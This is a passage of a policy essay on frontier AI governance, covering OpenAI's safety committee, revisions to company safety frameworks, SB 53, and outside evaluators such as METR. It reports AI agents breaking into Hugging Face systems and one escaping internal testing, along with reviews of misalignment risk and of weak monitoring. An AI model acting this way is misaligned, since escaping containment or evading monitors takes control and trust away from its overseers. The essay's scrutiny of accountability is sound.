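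The other promise due in the first year was a public report on OpenAI's progress towards its mission, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The agreement requires a report "at least annually" without setting a date for the first, so OpenAI can argue that it isn't late yet. It also doesn't say what else a report must cover, so one could consist mostly of grants and medical discoveries. Not For Private Gain has asked for specifics, such as when the committee used its powers, how staff informed it of incidents, and how many people work for it. Without these, outsiders would learn little from the report about whether the committee can do its job.

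### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI may list its shares in 2027 or sooner. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments of Vélez and Vince to those plans. Anthropic's founders tightened their control of the company before its listing. OpenAI would find it harder to do the same quietly, because the Foundation would have to approve in writing any cut to its rights and give California three weeks' notice.

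The Foundation could still agree to such a cut. Most of its powers last only as long as it holds the Class N shares. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give them up, and nine of its members also serve the company. The committee's approval right looks less secure than the power to appoint directors because it rests partly on an unpublished contract. The two sides could make a material change to that contract without the attorney general's consent, though they would have to send him the change promptly.

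New shareholders would also dilute the Foundation. If its stake fell to 10 percent, the other shareholders could remove a director with about 74 percent of their own votes, down from 90 percent when the restructuring closed, though they still could not choose the successor. A greater danger is that quarterly results and a daily share price would make each delay more expensive, leading the committee to ask for fewer delays.

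A listing could help outsiders in one respect, because OpenAI would have to describe its governance in a prospectus, as Anthropic did, and might have to publish the contract that defines what the committee can approve. Investors would want to know how easily a few part-time directors could delay the company's most valuable product. The public needs the same information to judge whether those directors could stop an unsafe release.

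## Public safety commitments and the power to change them

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but someone first has to decide what would make one too dangerous. Most leading developers set this out in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Outsiders can hold a company to its framework only until the company changes it.

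### What makes a promise credible

A promise to stop developing a model is most useful when the company least wants to keep it. People who write about AI policy therefore often compare such promises to Odysseus's plan for the Sirens in the *Odyssey*. He wants to hear them without steering his ship towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his later orders.

A credible promise has to be specific enough for people to agree on what would break it. Outsiders have to be able to see a breach, and the company has to lose something if it commits one. The company also must not be able to rewrite the promise by itself.

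Suppose a company would gain B by breaking a promise. It would lose F if caught, which happens with probability q. Changing the promise openly would cost it R, mostly through bad publicity. A company that cares only about these sums keeps the promise when B is smaller than both qF and R. If F is $1 billion and q is one half, the expected penalty should deter the company from breaking the promise for less than $500 million. But if changing the promise costs only $10 million, the company will change it whenever it would gain more than that. Heavier penalties for a breach don't help, because the company changes the promise instead of breaking it.

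### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more capable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. Its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has two conditional promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or have dramatically sped up AI progress.

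The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches their precautions. In any other situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

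These conditions will rarely hold. Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), so Anthropic probably won't often have clear evidence that nobody else will catch up soon. The second promise depends on every serious competitor being careful, which is when a pause matters least.

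Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

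All three stemmed from the worry that a company pausing alone would only let careless rivals set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism.

Anthropic could have kept the wording of its old promise and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them. It said it considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favour, since outsiders would have found a quiet redefinition much harder to notice than an open change.

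Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who argued for the change, defended it the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had irrevocably bound itself to the policy. But Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, where one developer pauses and others carry on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". It removed the promise in anticipation of a conflict between safety and competition, so nobody knows what it would have done if that conflict had occurred while the promise was in place.

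The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but still thought it had broken them. He argued that people had relied on the promises and that the reversal would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. In a second post, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

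Both men may be right, because they are answering different questions. Karnofsky is right about what the text allowed. But some people chose employers or policies partly because they believed the promise, and a clause reserving the right to amend it is little comfort to them. The episode also shows that Anthropic can change the policy without the agreement of anyone outside the company. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees.

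### When is a change a broken promise?

Companies should revise safety policies as they learn. A rule written in 2023 for chatbots would fit agents badly, and a company that could never change it might follow a useless procedure while missing a real danger. A revision looks more like learning than a broken promise if it rests on something the company could not have known before, and if the company announces it well before the old rule would have required it to act.

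The critic who called Anthropic untrustworthy in November 2025 listed several earlier changes to its policy. Readers can check three of them against Anthropic's changelog.

The clearest case of bad timing came on May 14, 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders trying to steal a model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that level. Anthropic published the change and explained that the main danger at that level was that many ordinary users might get help with weapons. It thought they were more likely to do this by tricking the model than by stealing it, and that the few employees who could steal it added little risk. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it a year earlier. Making it so soon before the standard took effect suggests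 that the company had found it could not meet the standard.

A second change was more defensible but poorly disclosed. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It dropped this promise in October 2024 without listing the removal among that version's notable changes, and acknowledged it only in the March 2025 changelog, which presented it as a new decision. Anthropic's reason was that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, which a company might learn by trying to keep such a promise.

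The third change is the hardest to excuse. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause in training. Later versions of the policy omit that promise, and the changelog contains no record of the removal or reason for it. The promise may have been the most useful sentence in the policy, because a company that has set aside money for a pause can decide on the merits whether to pause. Anthropic's huge commitments to buy computing power have since made a pause harder to afford.

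Some revisions have made Anthropic's commitments more demanding. In 2024 it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in 2025 it added another for weapons development. In April 2026 it gave its trustees the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But since May 2025, Anthropic has mostly loosened the rules that could stop its work or force it to buy expensive security, and tightened the rules on reporting and review. Reports are useful to outsiders, but they burden Anthropic much less than a pause would.

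Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and grades its own progress on them. It says these are not hard commitments. One goal was to build a way of finding holes in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Many binding promises are less specific or are never kept. But meeting a goal like this improves the safeguards around a model and doesn't determine whether the company should build it.

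### The first test of the new policy

In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. The threshold now requires that progress run at about double the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI, that automation be a plausible cause, and that further acceleration be likely. Anthropic said it would not count a case in which AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the company's August report, Mowshowitz predicted that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the result.

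METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's main finding, published on November 5, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. METR's estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Still, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

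Two weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its safety policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. On November 30, Amodei postponed the first stage of training for the company's next model from November to January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and began waiting 14 days before using newly trained models for research on later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

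The delays are real evidence about Anthropic's present leaders, who put off valuable work when rivals were close, but they are weaker evidence about the policy. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had prompted them and that he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard. He presented the delays as a choice, and he could have chosen otherwise. He also called them costly, but the cost is hard to judge. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day he announced the delays, and the company had raised $81 billion from its stock market listing less than two weeks earlier. A delay that Anthropic could not afford, or that investors hated, would be a better test.

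### Google and Meta

Google made its commitments conditional on rivals' actions a year before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The same week, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

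A company can also avoid keeping a promise by redefining a word in it. Google had joined other developers in promising to publish safety information about its significant new models. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, the usual report came weeks later. Google explained that the first release had been "experimental", a distinction users could reasonably question because the model was already open to the public. That August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its promise. Google maintained that it was honouring its commitments.

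In its first framework, in February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk, but a model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival's model already offered attackers the same help, Meta's would not count as critical. Because the framework had this exception from the start, Meta had less need than Anthropic to amend its commitments when competition increased.

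When a company revises a public commitment, its motives can be hard to identify. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg committed Meta to publishing its models' weights for the long term. A year later, he wrote that safety concerns would require the company to be careful about what it published. Keeping the weights private allows Meta to withdraw a dangerous model, but it also stops competitors from using Meta's work for free. The change therefore gives outsiders little evidence of whether safety or commercial interest prevailed.

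### How the promises score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what frameworks commit companies to. It assesses twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of framework and criterion, it gives a score, the supporting passages and the reasoning, so readers can dispute any score.

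Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The benchmark is demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where copying the best practices would have scored 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Companies can name an executive responsible for risk or have internal auditors check the work without a scientific breakthrough, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. None reached 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept.

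Stelling and colleagues also found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" around the most important decisions, including whether to pause. Nobody can prove that a company failed to consider something. They caution that they scored the presence of commitments, not their quality or whether anyone followed them. They gave their top score to Anthropic's policy as it stood before the company gave up its promise to pause.

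In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used public disclosures to score 16 companies on the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. The average score was only a little above half, though OpenAI reached 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security but not disclosed it. A company that wants to be trusted can describe its security in general terms without helping thieves.

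At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. Twenty eventually signed, and by the end of 2025 Stelling and colleagues could find twelve frameworks to assess. A large minority of the signatories therefore seem to have missed the commitment, even though a promise to publish is the easiest kind to check. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft on time but took about six months to finish the final version it had promised within three.

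The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade companies on their overall conduct. In the December 2025 edition, eight experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control or a similar catastrophe. These grades involve more judgement than the other scores, and the institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI. But the companies rank in roughly the same order in all these assessments, and the largest gaps are where a promise would be most burdensome to keep.

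### When a law enforces the company's own words

California changed the legal status of these frameworks with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train the largest models and have revenue above $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish any material change within 30 days along with the reasons. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. (The law also protects employees who report certain dangers.)

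SB 53 makes changes easier to see and breaches more expensive, though the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is what a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every ten minutes. The law does much less to stop a company from rewriting its promises. It prescribes which topics a framework must cover but mostly leaves the company to decide how demanding to be. A cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less, because it can be fined only for breaking commitments it has published.

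OpenAI's conduct fits that prediction. It uses its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 to decide whether a model is safe to release. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found that the second, which is legally enforceable, was weaker.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
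|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical capability | OpenAI stops further development | No such promise |
| Testing by outsiders | OpenAI works with third parties on tests of models and safeguards | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Who judges the risk | An internal Safety Advisory Group | No such assignment |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely left out |

The last row matters a great deal because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. OpenAI could also face legal trouble over it, since SB 53 requires a framework to address internal use.

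Anthropic similarly separates its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which deals with SB 53. There are innocent reasons to have two documents, since a legal definition of catastrophic risk may not match the dangers a company worries about most. But readers who see an ambitious policy on a company's website may assume it is legally binding. A company could prevent this misunderstanding by stating next to each promise whether it accepts legal liability for breaking it.

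OpenAI was also late in updating its Preparedness Framework. It had promised to add safeguards for models with critical capabilities before any model reached that level, but it announced an update only in August 2026, when it already suspected that Astra had reached it. When Not For Private Gain reviewed this in September, OpenAI had still not published the new safeguards, so it was choosing its precautions for Astra as it went along. Later that month, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026). As at Anthropic, the outcome depended more on the company's judgement at the time than on its written rules.

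### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having high cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards against such a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

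OpenAI responded that the wording was ambiguous. According to Fortune, the company said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had both high cyber capability and the ability to act independently over long periods, and that its tests had not shown the second ability. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

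OpenAI may well have intended the meaning it later gave. But it wrote the sentence, interpreted it and ran the tests that decided whether it applied. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a similar rule for safety frameworks would give companies a reason to write clearly, whereas without one vague wording protects them. OpenAI published its narrower framework three months after the accusation. Nobody has shown that the accusation led to the change, though any company would notice that its detailed promises had attracted the complaint.

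No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a developer violating its own framework, which may explain why the attorney general's November lawsuit against OpenAI relied on older laws.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Union's rules deal better with the temptation to promise less. Developers can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a code of practice, which specifies what a framework must contain. They must also give the framework to a regulator, the EU AI Office. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the Act.

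### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries have tried to govern themselves through published promises. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care. The industry's main trade association required every member to accept the programme's codes on pollution and safety. But for years nobody outside a company checked whether it followed them, and the association did not punish members who fell behind.

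*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) used federal records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies. Members did not reduce their pollution faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they reduced it more slowly, so membership was a poor sign of good conduct. King and Lenox concluded that bad performers could join for the reputation and change little.

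The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later also found that the programme had not reduced pollution, and estimated that members' plants polluted about 16 percent more than they otherwise would have. But in a separate study they found that members had roughly two thirds fewer accidents. One plausible explanation is that an explosion harms the company's own workers and plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If so, AI developers would be more likely to keep voluntary promises about failures that embarrass them or lose them customers than promises about harms that fall on everyone else.

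The nuclear industry did better. American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its inspectors, many of them borrowed from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives learn one another's grades in private, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argued that this worked because another serious accident anywhere could have ended the whole industry, so each company had a strong interest in how the others behaved.

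Even so, INPO needed help from the government. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting much improvement. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

AI developers share some of that common fate, as the political reaction to the incidents of 2026 showed. But AI developers compete for the same customers, while most nuclear utilities at the time were regional monopolies and could share safety lessons without losing business. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, which may encourage frankness but gives the public little information. People living near a reactor have had to rely mainly on the regulator, which can shut it down. No American agency yet has comparable power to close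 an AI laboratory that breaks its own rules.

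## External evaluators, auditors and regulators

Since no American agency can close an AI laboratory, outsiders mostly examine one by invitation, on terms that vary widely. Some external evaluators see raw internal data, while others see only a finished report. A developer may let evaluators publish what they like or insist on approving it first. Evaluators may also depend on the developer for money, and few can make it stop what it is doing.

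An outside body can have access to a developer, freedom to publish or the power to intervene without having the others, though people often use the word "independent" to cover all three. An evaluator who works inside the laboratory under a strict confidentiality agreement cannot tell the public anything, and a newspaper can print almost anything but has very little access. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that independent evaluators today "can look and warn, but not stop". The table shows where the main arrangements stood in early December 2026, including the auditors that six companies have promised the White House they will hire.

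| Outsider | Access to evidence | Freedom to publish | Source of money | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's risk report in October | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto | Donations | None |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | No veto, but some redactions | Donations | None |
| Auditors under the White House accord | For each company to settle | No stated duty to publish | The company | None |
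| US agencies testing models before release | The model, up to 30 days early | At the government's discretion | Taxes | None |
| European Commission | Can demand documents and access to models | Within confidentiality rules | Taxes | Can restrict or recall a model on the EU market |

### METR's review of the August risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models as they stood on July 15. One chapter covered misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably aren't hiding strong abilities from testers, and that they are very unlikely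 to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It adds that if some misalignment did get through, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

METR, the nonprofit that later measured how fast Anthropic was improving its models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or block its publication.

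Their best guess was that Anthropic's estimate of the risk was about right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards. This is less durable reassurance than Anthropic offered, because it lasts only until a more capable model arrives, while good training and monitoring might carry over to that model.

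They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version contained examples, missing from the public one, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason for leaving these out, since a list of what the monitors missed would help anyone trying to evade them, possibly including future models trained on the text. But careful readers of the public version would still have been too confident in the monitoring, and could not have known it.

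The reviewers added that they were not confident their methods would have detected a higher risk. This greatly affects how strongly their agreement supports the company's claim to be safe. Suppose a light review endorses a safe company 95 percent of the time and an unsafe one 80 percent of the time. An endorsement then multiplies the odds that the company is safe by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If a deeper review endorsed safe companies just as often but unsafe ones only 20 percent of the time, the factor would be 4.75. A review that always ended in an endorsement would leave the odds unchanged, however eminent the reviewers.

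An outside review can raise confidence only if it could also have lowered it, and METR's review of Anthropic did some of both. It supported Anthropic's conclusion but undermined most of the reasons given for it. Someone who had trusted Anthropic because of its safeguards should trust it less after reading the review. Anthropic had invited the scrutiny, and a less confident company might conclude from this result that inviting reviewers is a mistake.

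Anthropic made no redactions to the October review. Its comments led METR to clarify some wording and improve a point of method, but Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. The veto is still a problem because, if a developer blocked a damaging review, outsiders might never learn that it existed and would see only the reviews the developer had let through.

An earlier review had more effect on what Anthropic wrote. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR then published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Publishing both was a good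 idea because readers could see what the company had changed after an outsider objected.

### The November redactions

METR had more evidence and different terms for its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could still redact anything that was not public, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

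METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so readers could not follow all of the reasoning. Mowshowitz noted that these redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might keep AI progress from accelerating further. Whether such bottlenecks exist is perhaps the most important question in the study.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded on the day of publication. In a statement reproduced by the Indian news site ETV Bharat, he acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions by saying that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show rivals how to go faster, which would increase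 the danger METR was worried about.

The second reason is serious, but it always favors redaction, as the first does, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction protects the public and how much protects the company's lead. McCandlish may not be able to tell either. A third party who could read the redacted passages and decide whether each redaction is justified would help more than a fuller explanation from Anthropic. METR's right to say that something important is missing is a partial substitute, since it at least lets readers know how far they are relying on METR's word.

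### Employee-level access

In September 2026, before either review came out, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading developer give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other developers. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

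Anthropic began to carry out its pledge within about a month. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

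These terms are much better than those of the October review, and Anthropic seems to have needed some persuading. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. Progress at OpenAI is harder to assess. By late November it had evaluators that Mowshowitz called "somewhat embedded" in *AI #195*.

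Most of Anthropic's other evaluators will have less freedom than METR, which is in the top of three planned tiers of access. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier, and its job is to review the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. That chapter discloses that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors. The Next Web considered this the most serious disclosure in the report. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but it has given the organization reviewing that chapter the weakest right to publish. It says it may expand that right later.

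Embedding had one useful effect before the METR team moved in. In August, while gathering test transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its own search for unauthorised access had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the set contained a fourth incident. The company then widened its search from 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might have found the missing set anyway, but people tend to check their records more carefully when an outsider is about to read them.

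Giving outsiders access also creates risks. All four incidents took place in tests that the same outside partner had built for Anthropic. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its own access keys in March and ran up a large bill on public AI models. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach its internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both episodes near-misses and spent more on security. A developer that refuses outsiders access on security grounds may therefore have a legitimate concern.

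### How independent is METR?

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's role as a check on Anthropic is close to a sham, because METR has too few staff, too many ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to withdraw.

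Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give it access and tokens, which are credits for using their models, and METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the first requirement, but it is less clear that an organisation that tests frontier models can be operationally independent of the few companies that have them.

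In early 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) that needing good relations with the companies had shaped its process, how hard it pushed back on redactions, and how it treated some unflattering claims.

Gyges wrote in September, and METR's next two reviews are evidence against the worst version of the charge, that METR is captured. A captured evaluator is unlikely to have called its host's report "far from adequate" or suggested that the host had crossed its own warning threshold without noticing. The danger is more likely to be in what METR leaves out, which outsiders cannot measure.

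The point about revocable authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors work for public authorities that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, and the bank can't remove them. American national banks pay for their own supervision, but this does less harm than it might because the fees are compulsory, so a bank can't withhold them when it dislikes a finding. Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. Doing so would cause a scandal, which gives METR some protection, but the company could also answer METR's questions more slowly or choose a more agreeable evaluator next time. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision also began by agreement among the banks and only later became law. Amodei's comparison may therefore turn out to be fair, but embedded evaluators don't yet have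 the legal powers that bank supervisors have.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

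The deadlines came later, on December 3, when the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The board committees are also to meet by that January date, although CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes softer wording, that the companies "will aim to" do this.

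Each company chooses its own auditor and pays for the audit unless someone else does. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a method of testing. The signatories will meet to work out standards among themselves. The auditor must assess only whether the company's controls are working as intended, so a company that sets modest goals for its controls could pass.

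The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses the deadline. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as corporate self-policing. A company that advertised an audit it never commissioned might face a claim for misleading the public, like the one California has brought against OpenAI, but that would punish the false statement, not the missing audit.

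The accord could still matter. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let evaluators in, but the accord also covers Meta and Musk's company, which have published much weaker safety commitments. Once there are six auditors, people can ask each of them what they saw. The accord also leaves room for a later law requiring what the companies are by then already doing.

The federal government also has some direct access to new models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes an order of June 2026 that encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days with a new model before its release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify by running a secret benchmark, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before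 anyone else*. Government testers have no commercial stake in the results, and may know things about cyberattacks that no private evaluator does. But the scheme is voluntary and gives them no power to block the release of a model that alarms them.

Amodei has said he would accept such a power. In a reply to the policy campaigner Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei recalled arguing publicly in June that the government should be able to block releases. Anthropic later shared a draft bill with Congress, and Calvin complained that it would set an enormously high bar for using that power. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the episode better.

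The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This is the strongest authority any outsider has over these companies, but it applies to models on the European market, so it would do little about an agent that escapes during internal testing in San Francisco, as OpenAI's did in July.

### The case for frontier AI auditing

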